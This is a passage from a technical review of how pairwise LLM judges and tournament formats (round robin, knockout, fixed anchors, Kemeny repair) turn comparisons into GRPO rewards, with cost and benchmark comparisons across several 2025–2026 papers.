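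The penalty amounts to assuming, before any comparison, that strengths are probably near zero. It corresponds to a Gaussian prior on strengths, one of two priors that Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, recommends for rating teams. Another solution, described in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), is equivalent to giving each competitor one fictitious win and one fictitious loss.

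If the judge is consistent, every gap would be infinite without the penalty, so the size of the gaps depends on the penalty. Reasoning Arena fixes the penalty's strength at ½, whereas *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) adjusts the penalty to the data in a related model.

Finally, Reasoning Arena scales the strengths so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1. This discards the size of the gap between them. If the judge declared mostly ties, the strengths might run only from −0.1 to 0.1, but the rewards would still run from 0 to 1. GRPO would discard the same information anyway when it divides by the standard deviation. A developer who omits that division could use the unscaled strengths, so that groups with mostly ties produce smaller updates.

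### Results and judge cost

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model trained with groups of eight responses, and the judge was the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2. The score is an average over four mathematics tests, a science test and a coding test.

| Reward | Groups judged | Calls per judged group | Average calls per group | Responses generated per step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
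| Correctness only | 0% | 0 | 0 | 908 | 46.3 |
| Correctness, with pointwise scores for uniform groups | 47% | 8 | 3.8 | 660 | 51.3 |
| Round robin for all groups | 100% | 28 | 28 | 465 | 51.6 |
| Correctness, with round robin for uniform groups | 45% | 28 | 12.5 | 459 | 53.5 |
| Correctness, with live comparisons for uniform groups | 43% | 18 | 7.7 | 455 | 53.9 |

Judging only the uniform groups scored 1.9 points higher than judging every group and took less than half the calls. This supports keeping the correctness reward in groups where it differs between responses. The paper labels the run that judges every group "ArenaRL", but that run uses a round robin rather than ArenaRL's seeded knockout.

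The live version scored 0.4 points above the round robin, too little to show that it is better. It led by 4.4 points on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and trailed by 3.2 on the 2024 one. These results suggest that 18 comparisons can replace 28 without much loss. They can't show how much the Bradley-Terry fit contributes, because no run combines live opponents with raw win rates.

The benefit of comparisons over pointwise scores is also uncertain. The pointwise judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0 reserved for incorrect responses and 1 for completely correct ones. This scale produces many ties in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so a finer one would have made the comparison fairer. Even so, adding these scores raised the average by 5.0 points, about two-thirds of the live version's total gain.

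### Waiting for the slowest response

The live schedule is designed for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate responses while others update the policy. One long response can hold up its whole group. While the group waits, the policy keeps changing, so the finished responses come from an increasingly outdated version and become less useful for training.

Tournament-GRPO can't set up its first round until all the responses are finished, and its rounds must run one after another. GRRM also needs the complete group before its single call. Reasoning Arena can compare the early responses while the later ones are still being written, and the last to finish needs only three comparisons, instead of seven in a round robin.

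The measured times don't show whether this reduces waiting. Compared with correctness rewards alone, a training step took 27% less time with live comparisons and 41% less with the round robin. The policy trained with live comparisons wrote long responses, which may explain why its steps were slower than the round robin's. Both versions saved time mainly by using groups that ordinary training would have discarded, which halved the number of responses generated per step.

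Starting early can also waste judge calls. If the first six answers are correct, the program may make 12 comparisons before a wrong seventh answer makes them unnecessary. The average of 7.7 calls is 18 times the share of groups that stayed uniform, so it leaves out any wasted comparisons. The time savings also depend on extra hardware to run the judge, which *Reasoning Arena* acknowledges as a drawback.

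## Ranking-based Reward Construction and fixed anchor responses

Tournament-GRPO and Reasoning Arena compare each response only with others in its group. Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, can also compare responses with anchors that stay the same throughout training. RRC replaces the common shortcut of using the verdict's probability as the reward. The researchers blame that shortcut for the lost accuracy described in the first section.

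### Why the probability of a verdict makes a poor reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a pairwise judge has finished its reasoning and is about to write "A" or "B", a program can read the probability of each letter. The shortcut uses this probability as the reward. The current policy writes one reference response by greedy decoding, the judge compares each response in the group with it, and the reward is

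rᵢ = P(the judge names response i | prompt, response i, reference, reasoning)

This takes one judge call per response and gives a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a graded score.

But the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the judge writes it. Once the judge has written that A is more accurate and better organized, "A" is almost certain to follow, even if the judge might just as easily have argued for B. A formula in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

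P(verdict) = Σ P(verdict | critique) × P(critique)

The sum runs over all the critiques the judge might write. Suppose 70% of them favour A and end with a 98% probability for A, while the other 30% favour B and end with 2% for A. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.69, but a single run gives either 0.98 or 0.02.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much reasoning narrows the spread of a judge's verdict probabilities. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell proportionally much less, from 0.318 to 0.215. They also tested a pointwise judge that reasoned before giving a label, and found that 42.3% of its label probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

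Collapsed probabilities cause two problems in GRPO. If four responses have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, their advantages are 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01, which reflect little more than whether each response beat the reference. If all four beat the reference, their probabilities are all close to 1, and GRPO magnifies the tiny differences between them.

Removing the reasoning restores the spread but can make the judge less accurate. In the RewardBench test, using the average of the verdict distribution, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without reasoning, while GPT-4o rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. Another option is to average the probabilities over several critiques, which approximates the sum in the formula. Wang and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter judge, using as many judge calls as RRC. The policy reached 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 31.4% when the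 judge wrote a single critique and 36.4% when the reward counted wins within the group. Collapse therefore can't be the only problem with the shortcut. Its use of a single reference may be another, because repeated comparisons with the same opponent don't show how a response would do against others.

The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reads one solution to a mathematics problem and, without generating any reasoning, gives the probability that the solution's final answer is correct. The researchers average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions. They leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between probabilities affects the policy update.

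A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained this way improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, about the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key as its reward. Random rewards raised its score by only 0.65 points. The calibration was less reliable on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, where the average probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. Probabilities can evidently make good rewards when there is a fact to calibrate them against, but there is no equivalent label for how much better one essay is than another.

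### Counting wins in the group or over anchors

RRC replaces the probability with a count of wins, in one of two ways. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response earns 0.1 points per win. GRPO cancels the factor of 0.1, so the advantages are the same as those from Pref-GRPO's win rates.

The factor did affect the results, however. They were stable between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined above 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that large values amplify noise, but GRPO would cancel a larger factor too. A likelier cause is the format reward, which gives policies trained to reason an extra point for using the required tags. At a factor of 0.1, the best of eight responses earns 0.7 points for its wins, less than it earns for its format. At a factor of 10, it earns 70 points for its wins, so the format reward hardly matters.

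In anchor-guided ranking, a frozen reference policy writes a set of anchor responses for each prompt before training. The judge compares every response in the group with every anchor, but never compares two responses from the group with each other. Each response's reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors it beats.

Unlike group wins, this method can recover some of the spacing between responses. Suppose four anchors deserve scores of 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and the judge always prefers the response with the higher score. The table uses the two sets of scores from the first section, 8, 7, 4, 1 and 8, 3, 2, 1, which have the same order but different gaps. The responses beat 4, 3, 2 and 0 anchors in the first group and 4, 1, 1 and 0 in the second.

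| Response | First group, advantage from scores | From anchor wins | Second group, advantage from scores | From anchor wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| C | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| D | −1.46 | −1.52 | −0.93 | −1.00 |

Group wins would give B an advantage of 0.45 in both groups. The anchors correctly give it a positive advantage in the first group and a negative one in the second, because they show how B compares with responses outside the group.

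Wang and colleagues claim that both methods reflect the size of the difference in quality because a much better response beats more opponents. The claim fails for group wins whenever the judge is consistent, as B's identical advantages show. It holds roughly for anchors, but only where there are anchors between the responses. In the second group, B and C tie because no anchor falls between them. Real anchors also won't be evenly spaced. They cluster around the typical quality of the reference policy's responses, so the reward estimates the share of those responses that a new response would beat.

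### Repairing cycles with a Kemeny ranking

To repair cycles, RRC can have the judge vote several times on each pair and then look for the Kemeny ranking, the order that contradicts the fewest votes. If a response wins all its comparisons, the Kemeny ranking puts it first. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows that finding this ranking is the same task as breaking every cycle by removing the verdicts with the least total weight. No known method finds this ranking quickly for large groups.

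RRC uses a quick approximation. It takes the pair with the widest lead in votes and fixes its order, along with any order that follows from earlier decisions. If A is above B and B is above D, for example, A must be above D. It then moves to the next widest lead and ignores any verdict that would create a cycle. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair in the four-response example, and a majority wrongly prefers D to A:

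| Pair | Votes | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| B over D | 8–0 | 8 |
| A over C | 7–1 | 6 |
| B over C | 7–1 | 6 |
| A over B | 6–2 | 4 |
| C over D | 6–2 | 4 |
| D over A | 5–3 | 2 |

By the time the program reaches D and A, it has already placed A above B and B above D, so it ignores the last verdict. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, D, which contradicts 11 of the 48 votes, the fewest possible.

If the judge votes only once per pair, every lead is the same, so the repair has no basis for choosing which pair to start with. The program might then put A last, as Topological Consensus Rewards can. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues combine the repair with eight votes per pair. For groups of eight, a program could check every order, so the approximation is only necessary for larger groups.

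After the repair, a response's reward depends on how many others rank below it, so the rewards are evenly spaced, as in ArenaRL, whether the votes were 8–0 or 5–3.

Without the repair, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively. All four drops are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. These results, like those of Topological Consensus Rewards, are weak evidence that removing contradictory verdicts improves a policy.

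### What the controlled comparison shows

Wang and colleagues trained their scalar reward models and pairwise judges on the same 40,500 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. They first trained the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,000 example answers, then with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, using eight responses and eight anchors per prompt. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasoned before answering. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 give win rates against an older GPT-4 model, and WildBench scores answers from 0 to 100.

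| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 | – |
| Group wins | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Group wins, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
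| Anchor wins | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Anchor wins, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Rewards based on win counts outperformed rewards based on verdict probabilities on every benchmark. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are only about twice the standard error of a single score, but the same pattern appeared in all six settings tested, which varied the judge's size, the policy model and whether the policy reasoned. The gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

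The comparison with the scalar model is less controlled because the pairwise judge was also trained on the human annotators' written explanations, while the scalar model was trained only on their preferences. The explanations could account for some of the judge's lead.

The explanations can't account for the gain from replacing verdict probabilities with wins, since both use the same judge. But this change also increases the number of opponents each response is compared with, from a single reference to seven or eight. Summing the judge's probabilities over the same eight anchors would separate the two effects. If most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, their sum would nearly equal the number of wins, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from having more opponents.

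The choice between group wins and anchors matters less. With one vote per comparison, each method scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 in three of the six settings. Anchors scored higher on Arena-Hard v2 in all six, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, though they used more than twice as many comparisons.

More votes and more anchors both improved the results, with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that large sets contain too many similar anchors. Similar anchors would waste judge calls but shouldn't make the rewards worse, so the slight fall may just be variation between runs.

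### What anchors cost

Group wins compares every pair, so it needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The RRC paper gives this formula and calls the growth quadratic, but the sentence before that incorrectly puts the number on the order of N log N. The anchor method needs N × M comparisons with M anchors, which is fewer only when M is less than (N − 1)/2.

| Responses | Group wins | 4 anchors | 8 anchors | 16 anchors |
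|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 16 | 120 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| 32 | 496 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

Wang and colleagues describe an M below this limit as typical, but their main experiments use eight responses and eight anchors. That takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair of responses would take 28. With eight votes per comparison, the totals are 512 and 224 judge calls. For groups of eight, anchors save calls only if there are three or fewer.

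Training with anchors still took less time than training with group wins, 10.6 hours compared with 13.2. The number of calls can't explain this. Going from 8 calls per prompt (verdict probabilities) to 28 (group wins) added 2.7 hours, while going from 64 to 512 by adding votes to the anchor method added only 1.2. Scheduling may be part of the reason, since a response can be compared with its anchors as soon as it is finished, whereas group wins have to wait for both responses in each pair. The times depend on the setup, and anchors might take longer than group wins if fewer machines ran the judge.

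### Stable anchors and a policy that outgrows them

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for freezing the anchors. If the current policy writes them, each update to the policy also improves the anchors. The reward for a given response can then fall even though the response hasn't changed. They write the gradient of the training objective as two terms:

gradient = E[r × ∇ log π(response)] + E[∇r]

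Here π is the policy. The first term makes responses with high rewards more likely. The second term arises because the policy also determines the anchors, and it is zero if the anchors are frozen.

The argument is correct that the target moves, but the second term never enters a GRPO update, because GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers. GRPO also subtracts the group's mean, so if stronger anchors reduce every response's wins by two, the advantages stay the same. Rewarding wins within the group also creates a moving target, since all the opponents come from the current policy, yet it trained the policy about as well as using frozen anchors did. The experiments therefore give little evidence that freezing the anchors makes training more stable.

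A practical benefit of a frozen set, which the paper doesn't stress, is that the average number of anchors beaten shows whether the policy is improving according to the judge. Rewards based only on comparisons within the group can't show this.

The risk is that the policy comes to beat the anchors every time, which is why *Writing-Zero* rejected a reference from earlier training. Using several anchors doesn't remove this risk. Suppose each of eight responses has a 99% chance of beating each of eight anchors, independently. All 64 verdicts are then wins in 53% of groups, and exactly one is a loss in another 34%. When there is one loss, GRPO gives the response that lost an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38 each, so a single, possibly mistaken verdict determines the whole update. Adding anchors of the same quality helps only a little.

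RRC's policy probably didn't improve that much. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 27.4% to 41.3%, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies that it would beat its starting version about 65% of the time. If the starting version wrote the anchors, most groups would still contain both wins and losses, though longer training could change that.

Evidence from benchmarks also favours anchors close to the policy's own level. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) ranked 22 language models by comparing them with one anchor model at a time. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts when used as the anchor, so those comparisons couldn't separate its opponents. The ranking based on o3 correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.96 for a mid-strength anchor. Very weak anchors also did poorly,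 and a policy that has outgrown its anchors faces the same problem.

*RankBuffer* (2026) independently tests both RRC methods. It trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts in groups of eight, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both judge and evaluator. For the anchor method, it used seven existing responses per prompt from the public dataset Nectar, because the RRC paper doesn't specify a public reference policy. The score is an average over four benchmarks.

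| Reward | Judge calls | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 31,374 | 53.1 |
| Seven fixed anchors | 218,914 | 51.6 |
| Group wins | 104,028 | 57.7 |
| RankBuffer, Nectar anchors, updated | 36,861 | 57.3 |
| RankBuffer, Nectar anchors, frozen after first epoch | 36,227 | 55.0 |
| RankBuffer, policy's own anchors, updated | 28,378 | 55.3 |
| RankBuffer, policy's own anchors, frozen after first epoch | 28,108 | 56.5 |

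The fixed anchors did 6.1 points worse than group wins and slightly worse than pointwise scores, despite using about twice as many calls as group wins. This is a serious concern for fixed anchors, but it doesn't refute RRC's version, whose anchors come from a reference policy. Nectar's responses come from other models and may have been too easy to beat. *RankBuffer* doesn't report how often the policy beat all seven. It also lists identical judge token counts for both RRC methods despite the difference in calls, so at least one count is probably wrong.

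RankBuffer's own method also uses anchors but avoids equal rewards. It keeps an ordered list of anchors for each prompt, starting with four. In one call, the judge reads the whole list and places a new response between two anchors, or above or below all of them. If several responses get the same position, another call ranks them against each other, so eight responses that beat every anchor still get different rewards. Without this second ranking, the average score fell from 57.3 to 54.3.

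The program also adds anchors as the policy improves. When responses rank above the whole list, the best of them becomes the new top anchor. The program removes anchors that no longer have responses near them. With Nectar anchors, the list grew from 4 to about 7.5 responses, and by the last epoch 82% of the anchors in the top tenth of the list had entered as new top anchors.

Updating the list raised the score by 2.3 points when the anchors came from Nectar but lowered it by 1.2 when they came from the policy's own early responses. Each figure comes from a single setting, and changing the initial number of anchors moved the average by up to 1.9 points without a consistent pattern, so neither difference is conclusive.

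## How the methods compare in compute, consistency and scale

For a group of 16 responses, the pairwise methods need from 15 comparisons to 120 or more. The table counts comparisons per prompt, or scores for the pointwise judge, and assumes that the pairwise judge votes once and sees each pair in one order. The last column gives the number of rounds that must run one after another. A knockout's second round has to wait for the winners of the first, while a round robin can run all its comparisons at once.

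| Method | Formula | N = 8 | N = 16 | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | N | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Random reference | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Circle | N | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 3 or 4 |
| Swiss system | (N/2) log₂ N | 12 | 32 | 3 or 4 |
| Seeded knockout | 2N − 2 | 14 | 30 | 4 or 5 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 1 |
| n fixed anchors | nN | 8n | 16n | 1 |

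*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on its open model of the same name, describes a circular comparison method. The policy writes 16 responses, and the judge compares each with the next and the last with the first. Each response is compared with two others, so the group takes 16 judge calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

Judging both orders doubles the calls in every row except the first, and taking v votes multiplies the calls in every row by v. A round robin among 16 responses, in both orders and with four votes, takes 960 calls. Running M knockouts multiplies the knockout calls by M but adds no rounds, because the tournaments are independent and can run in parallel.

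The random reference, the circle and the knockout each use about one comparison per response, and they recover about the same amount of the ranking. The correlation between the rewards and the responses' true places is a useful measure of this, because GRPO discards the average and overall spread of the rewards. With a judge that never makes a mistake and a group of 16 responses, counting wins gives an average correlation of 0.72 in a random knockout and about 0.75 in the circle. A random reference gives 0.73 if the reference itself gets a reward halfway between a win and a loss. A round robin, which compares every pair, gives 1. At one comparison per response, the choice of arrangement therefore matters much less than whether to make more comparisons.

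The three low-compute formats fail in different ways. A random reference only splits the group in two, but it never puts a worse response above a better one. A knockout gives the same reward to all eight first-round losers, though some may have faced a strong opponent. In the circle, a mediocre response gets two wins if both its neighbours are weak, while a good one gets none if both its neighbours are excellent.

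### Tokens and time

The J1 judges generated about 500 tokens per pairwise verdict and about 350 per pointwise score. At those lengths, a round robin among 16 responses to one prompt takes about 60,000 tokens of judge output, while scoring each response once takes about 5,600. A scalar reward model generates no text and makes 16 forward passes, one per response.

The pairwise judge also reads more, because each response appears in 15 comparisons in the round robin. If each response is 1,000 tokens long, the judge reads 240,000 response tokens, while a pointwise judge or a scalar model reads 16,000. Reading takes less time per token than writing, because a language model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

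The relative overhead of judging depends on how much the policy writes. A round robin among 16 responses uses 60,000 judging tokens, or 3,750 per response, while one among eight uses 1,750 per response. Judging would take several times as many tokens as generation if the policy writes 700-token answers, but less than half as many if a reasoning policy writes 8,000 tokens per response. The judge is often the larger model, though, and a 32-billion-parameter judge needs four to five times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter policy.

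The same 60,000 tokens would cover about 171 pointwise scores, or 10 to 11 per response. With groups of eight, a round robin uses as many tokens as five pointwise scores per response. The fair comparison for a round robin is a pointwise judge that averages this many scores, which is a strong baseline. Song and colleagues averaged eight scores and came within half a point of the best pairwise judge in their comparison. They also report that a 14-billion-parameter policy trained with their judge rose from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro. Training with the answer key reached 66.6%, using four times as much data.

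In their timings, the pairwise judge took 2.7 times as long per training step as the pointwise one, a much smaller gap than the almost 11-fold difference in tokens with 16 responses. This is partly because the listed settings have only four responses per prompt, so a round robin takes six comparisons. At the J1 lengths, the pairwise judge would write 3,000 tokens and the pointwise judge 1,400, a ratio of 2.1. These timings are therefore a poor guide to the compute that larger groups need. The scalar model writes nothing but still took nearly two-thirds as long as the pointwise judge, so part of every timing must be reading and overhead.

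The number of rounds matters most when the judge has spare hardware. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token verdict takes 10 seconds. With enough machines, a round robin among 16 responses could finish in 10 seconds, while a knockout would take 40 seconds despite making an eighth as many calls. When the hardware is already busy, the total number of calls matters more. A batch of 128 prompts has 128 finals to judge at once, so even the last round of a knockout can keep the machines busy.

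A complete training run takes a lot of compute with any of these methods. In their Tournament-GRPO experiments, Yang and colleagues used between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU hours per run, depending on the tournament settings, or roughly 9 to 19 days on eight GPUs. Most of their results come from a single run, which is understandable given the compute required.

### What happens to a wrong or contradictory verdict

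The more comparisons a reward includes, the less one wrong verdict can change it. In a round robin among eight responses, a wrong verdict moves two win rates by 1/7 each. With a random reference, it reverses a response's whole reward. In a knockout, a wrong verdict in the first round can take the best response from three wins to none. Averaging over several anchors or repeated knockouts limits the effect of a wrong verdict, as a round robin does.

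Some formats can't reveal that the judge contradicts itself. A cycle among three responses shows up only if the judge compares all three pairs. A round robin among eight responses covers all 56 sets of three, while a random reference and a knockout cover none. ArenaRL's seeded knockout covers four to six, because the judge compares every response with the anchor, so each bracket match between two other responses completes a set of three. NVIDIA's circle can expose a contradiction only if all 16 verdicts go in the same direction around the circle.

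Fixed anchors allow a different consistency check. A consistent judge that prefers A to B must also prefer A to every anchor that B beats. If A beats the first anchor but loses to the second, while B loses to the first and beats the second, the four verdicts contradict each other. A program could count these cases without any extra judge calls. Ranking-based Reward Construction only adds up the wins, so its rewards don't show these contradictions.

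Topological Consensus Rewards and the Kemeny ranking depend on a round robin because they need enough comparisons to find a cycle before they can repair it. Scoring each response separately rules out cycles, but the scores can still vary between runs.

Balancing how often each response comes first can reduce position bias without doubling the number of judge calls. A round robin among eight responses can place each one first in three or four of its seven comparisons, so a constant bonus for the first position mostly cancels. The circle can place each response first once and second once. With a single random reference, each response has only one comparison, so the bonus doesn't cancel unless the judge runs again with the order swapped.

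Another option is to train the bias out of the judge. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), which compares each new response with an anchor, warns that a judge built from a pretrained language model can start with a strong position bias. Its training encourages the judge to give a response the same probability of being better, say 80%, in either position. If the judge always did this, one order would be enough. But J1's consistency reward removed only part of the bias, so a developer should measure what remains before dropping the second order.

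### What the rewards no longer show

A scalar reward model's scores contain information that win rates and ranks leave out, but GRPO would discard some of it in any case.

| Information in the scalar scores | After GRPO | In win rates or ranks |
|---|---|---|
| How good the group is as a whole | Lost | Lost |
| How far apart the responses are overall | Lost, unless the developer skips the division by s | Lost |
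| Which gaps within the group are wide | Kept | Lost if the verdicts are consistent |
| The order of the responses | Kept | Kept |

Suppose an easy prompt produces responses with scores of 8, 7, 4 and 1, and a hard one produces 3, 2.9, 2.6 and 2.3. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, 1.10, 0.73, −0.37 and −1.46, so training on the scalar scores doesn't reflect that the second group's responses are worse and closer together. Win rates discard the same information, so using them loses nothing more here. If the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation s, the scalar scores make the second update a tenth as large as the first, while win rates make both updates equal.

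Scalar scores are also only partly comparable between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every score for one prompt would not change the loss. A good answer to an easy prompt can therefore score differently from a good answer to a hard one. Score differences are comparable, because a one-point gap means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning on any prompt.

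Pointwise judges trained on pairs have a similar limitation. Song and colleagues describe their scores as consistent for ranking responses to a fixed prompt, because the training rewards only compare responses within a prompt. Bai and colleagues first trained their image judge on examples whose final scores human experts had calibrated, which gives its scale a meaning beyond one prompt. A judge's instructions can also describe what each score range means, as the IRPM judge's instructions do.

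#### Training curves

Using win rates as rewards makes training harder to monitor. GRPO's mean subtraction doesn't cause this problem, because developers usually plot the average reward before subtracting the mean. With a scalar reward model, any constant added to the scores for a prompt stays the same throughout training, so the trend in the average is informative even if the level is not. Win rates without ties always average one half, so their average, like that of BRPO's rewards, can't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

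Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve in Tournament-GRPO is not a reliable sign of convergence. They use it only to check that the reward computation works, and they measure the policy on separate benchmarks. Three knockouts among eight responses always award 21 points in total, but the average reward can still change because the points are scaled to the range from 0 to 1. If the best response wins all its matches for nine points and the worst gets none, the average is 0.29. If the totals run only from one to five, the average is 0.41. A rising curve could therefore mean that the tournaments agree less about the winner, with no change in quality.

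A developer can still track progress by regularly comparing a sample of new responses with a fixed set from the start of training. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a large change. Methods that use fixed anchors already produce such a win rate, but it stops being informative once the policy beats the anchors almost every time. The win rate measures progress only by the training judge's standards, so detecting whether the policy is exploiting that judge still requires a second judge or human readers.

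A developer may need to monitor the judge as well. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy is a software engineering agent that also acts as its own pairwise judge, so the judge changes with every update. Every 10 training steps, the paper compared 200 of the judge's verdicts with those of Kimi K2.5, a larger external model. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over the possible verdicts), was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Guessing on a balanced two-way choice would give about 0.5. Later in training, agreement fell somewhat although the agents kept improving on their tasks, and the average reward would not have revealed this decline.

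#### Learned value functions

PPO, the older algorithm, is more sensitive to the choice of reward. It trains an additional model, the value function, to estimate the final reward at each point in a response, and the difference between the actual reward and this estimate determines the update.

When the reward is a win rate, the value function's first estimate is easy because the expected reward before the response begins is one half for every prompt. Later estimates are harder because the value function has to predict whether an unfinished response will beat responses that aren't in its input, and the correct prediction changes as the policy improves. Suppose a response has a Bradley-Terry strength of 1. Early in training, when a typical opponent has a strength of 0, it wins 73% of the time. Once the typical opponent reaches 2, it wins only 27% of the time, so the value function has to be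 retrained to give the same response a lower estimate.

The makeup of the group adds more noise, because the same response might beat all seven opponents in a weak group and only two in a strong one. A scalar score, or the number of fixed anchors beaten, varies only with the judge. GRPO has no value function that would need a stable target, which is one reason rewards computed within a group suit it.

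### Adding other rewards

Developers often want to combine a reward for quality with another reward, such as one for passing a test or keeping the answer short. If the two rewards apply to different prompts, GRPO makes this easy because it rescales rewards separately for each prompt's group of responses. A batch can therefore include both a mathematics problem with rewards of 0 and 1 and an essay scored by win rates. Combining rewards is harder when both apply to the same response, because developers have to choose how much weight to give each one.

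In a consistently ranked group of four, the win rates of adjacent responses differ by 1/3, whether their scalar scores would have been 8 and 7.9 or 8 and 1. A length penalty of 0.2 on the better response therefore never reverses their order, while a penalty of 0.4 always does. With scalar scores, a penalty of 0.4 points would reverse 8 and 7.9 but not 8 and 1, so length would decide only between answers of similar quality. The effect on win rates also depends on group size, because adjacent responses in a group of eight differ by only 1/7, and a penalty of 0.2 is enough to reverse them.

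For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA added a length bonus that averages zero, multiplied by coefficients that the developers chose. If the optimizer subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does, centring the bonus has no effect on the advantages, and only the coefficients determine how strongly the policy favours short responses. The weights in the research papers are also a matter of choice. Yang and colleagues give a correctly formatted response as many points as separate the best and worst responses in the tournament, and in Ranking-based Reward Construction the format reward is worth ten wins.

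NVIDIA also uses the main kinds of reward in separate stages. After supervised fine-tuning, it applies reinforcement learning first on tasks that a program can check, then on human preferences, and then on the checkable tasks again. Preference rewards and correctness rewards therefore don't have to share a scale. However, a later stage might undo some of what the model learned in an earlier one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that training on a single kind of environment often damaged other abilities beyond recovery, so NVIDIA trained on all the checkable environments at once.

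A third approach gives correctness priority and uses the judge only to separate responses that are equally correct. Reasoning Arena does this in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares two runs on a programming task after both have produced a patch that passes all the tests. Its judge prefers the run that worked more efficiently, based its actions on causes it had actually found, and would be safer to reinforce. The judge's prompt also includes a few statistics about each run and an instruction not to rely on them alone.

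GRPO can still give such a tiebreaker more weight than intended. Suppose two of four runs pass the tests and earn 1, the other two earn 0, and the better passing run gets a bonus of 0.2. The advantages are 1.17 and 0.81 for the passing runs and −0.99 for each failing run, so correctness dominates. If all four pass and each gets a bonus proportional to its win rate, the advantages range from 1.34 to −1.34, however small the bonus is. A difference in style then affects the policy as strongly as a failed test does in other groups. Not dividing by s would keep the update proportional to the bonus.

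Rewards based on a list of criteria are easier to adjust later than rewards based on pairwise comparisons. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scoring two responses on the same criteria also gives a preference between them, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either response met. Suppose a correct final answer has a weight of 3 and supporting reasoning a weight of 1. A response with only the answer scores 0.75, and one with only the reasoning scores 0.25. A developer who later decides that reasoning deserves more weight can recompute the rewards from the recorded judgments, whereas a pairwise judge would have to compare the responses again. This advantage depends on the criteria covering what matters, because two responses that meet the same criteria tie even if a direct comparison would show a clear difference.

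### GOPO and the effect of ranking alone

Most experiments that replace scalar rewards with pairwise ones change two things at once. The new judge may rank the responses better, and the conversion to win rates or ranks also changes the spacing of the rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tested the spacing on its own. They kept the scalar reward model, sorted each group by its scores, and then used only the order:

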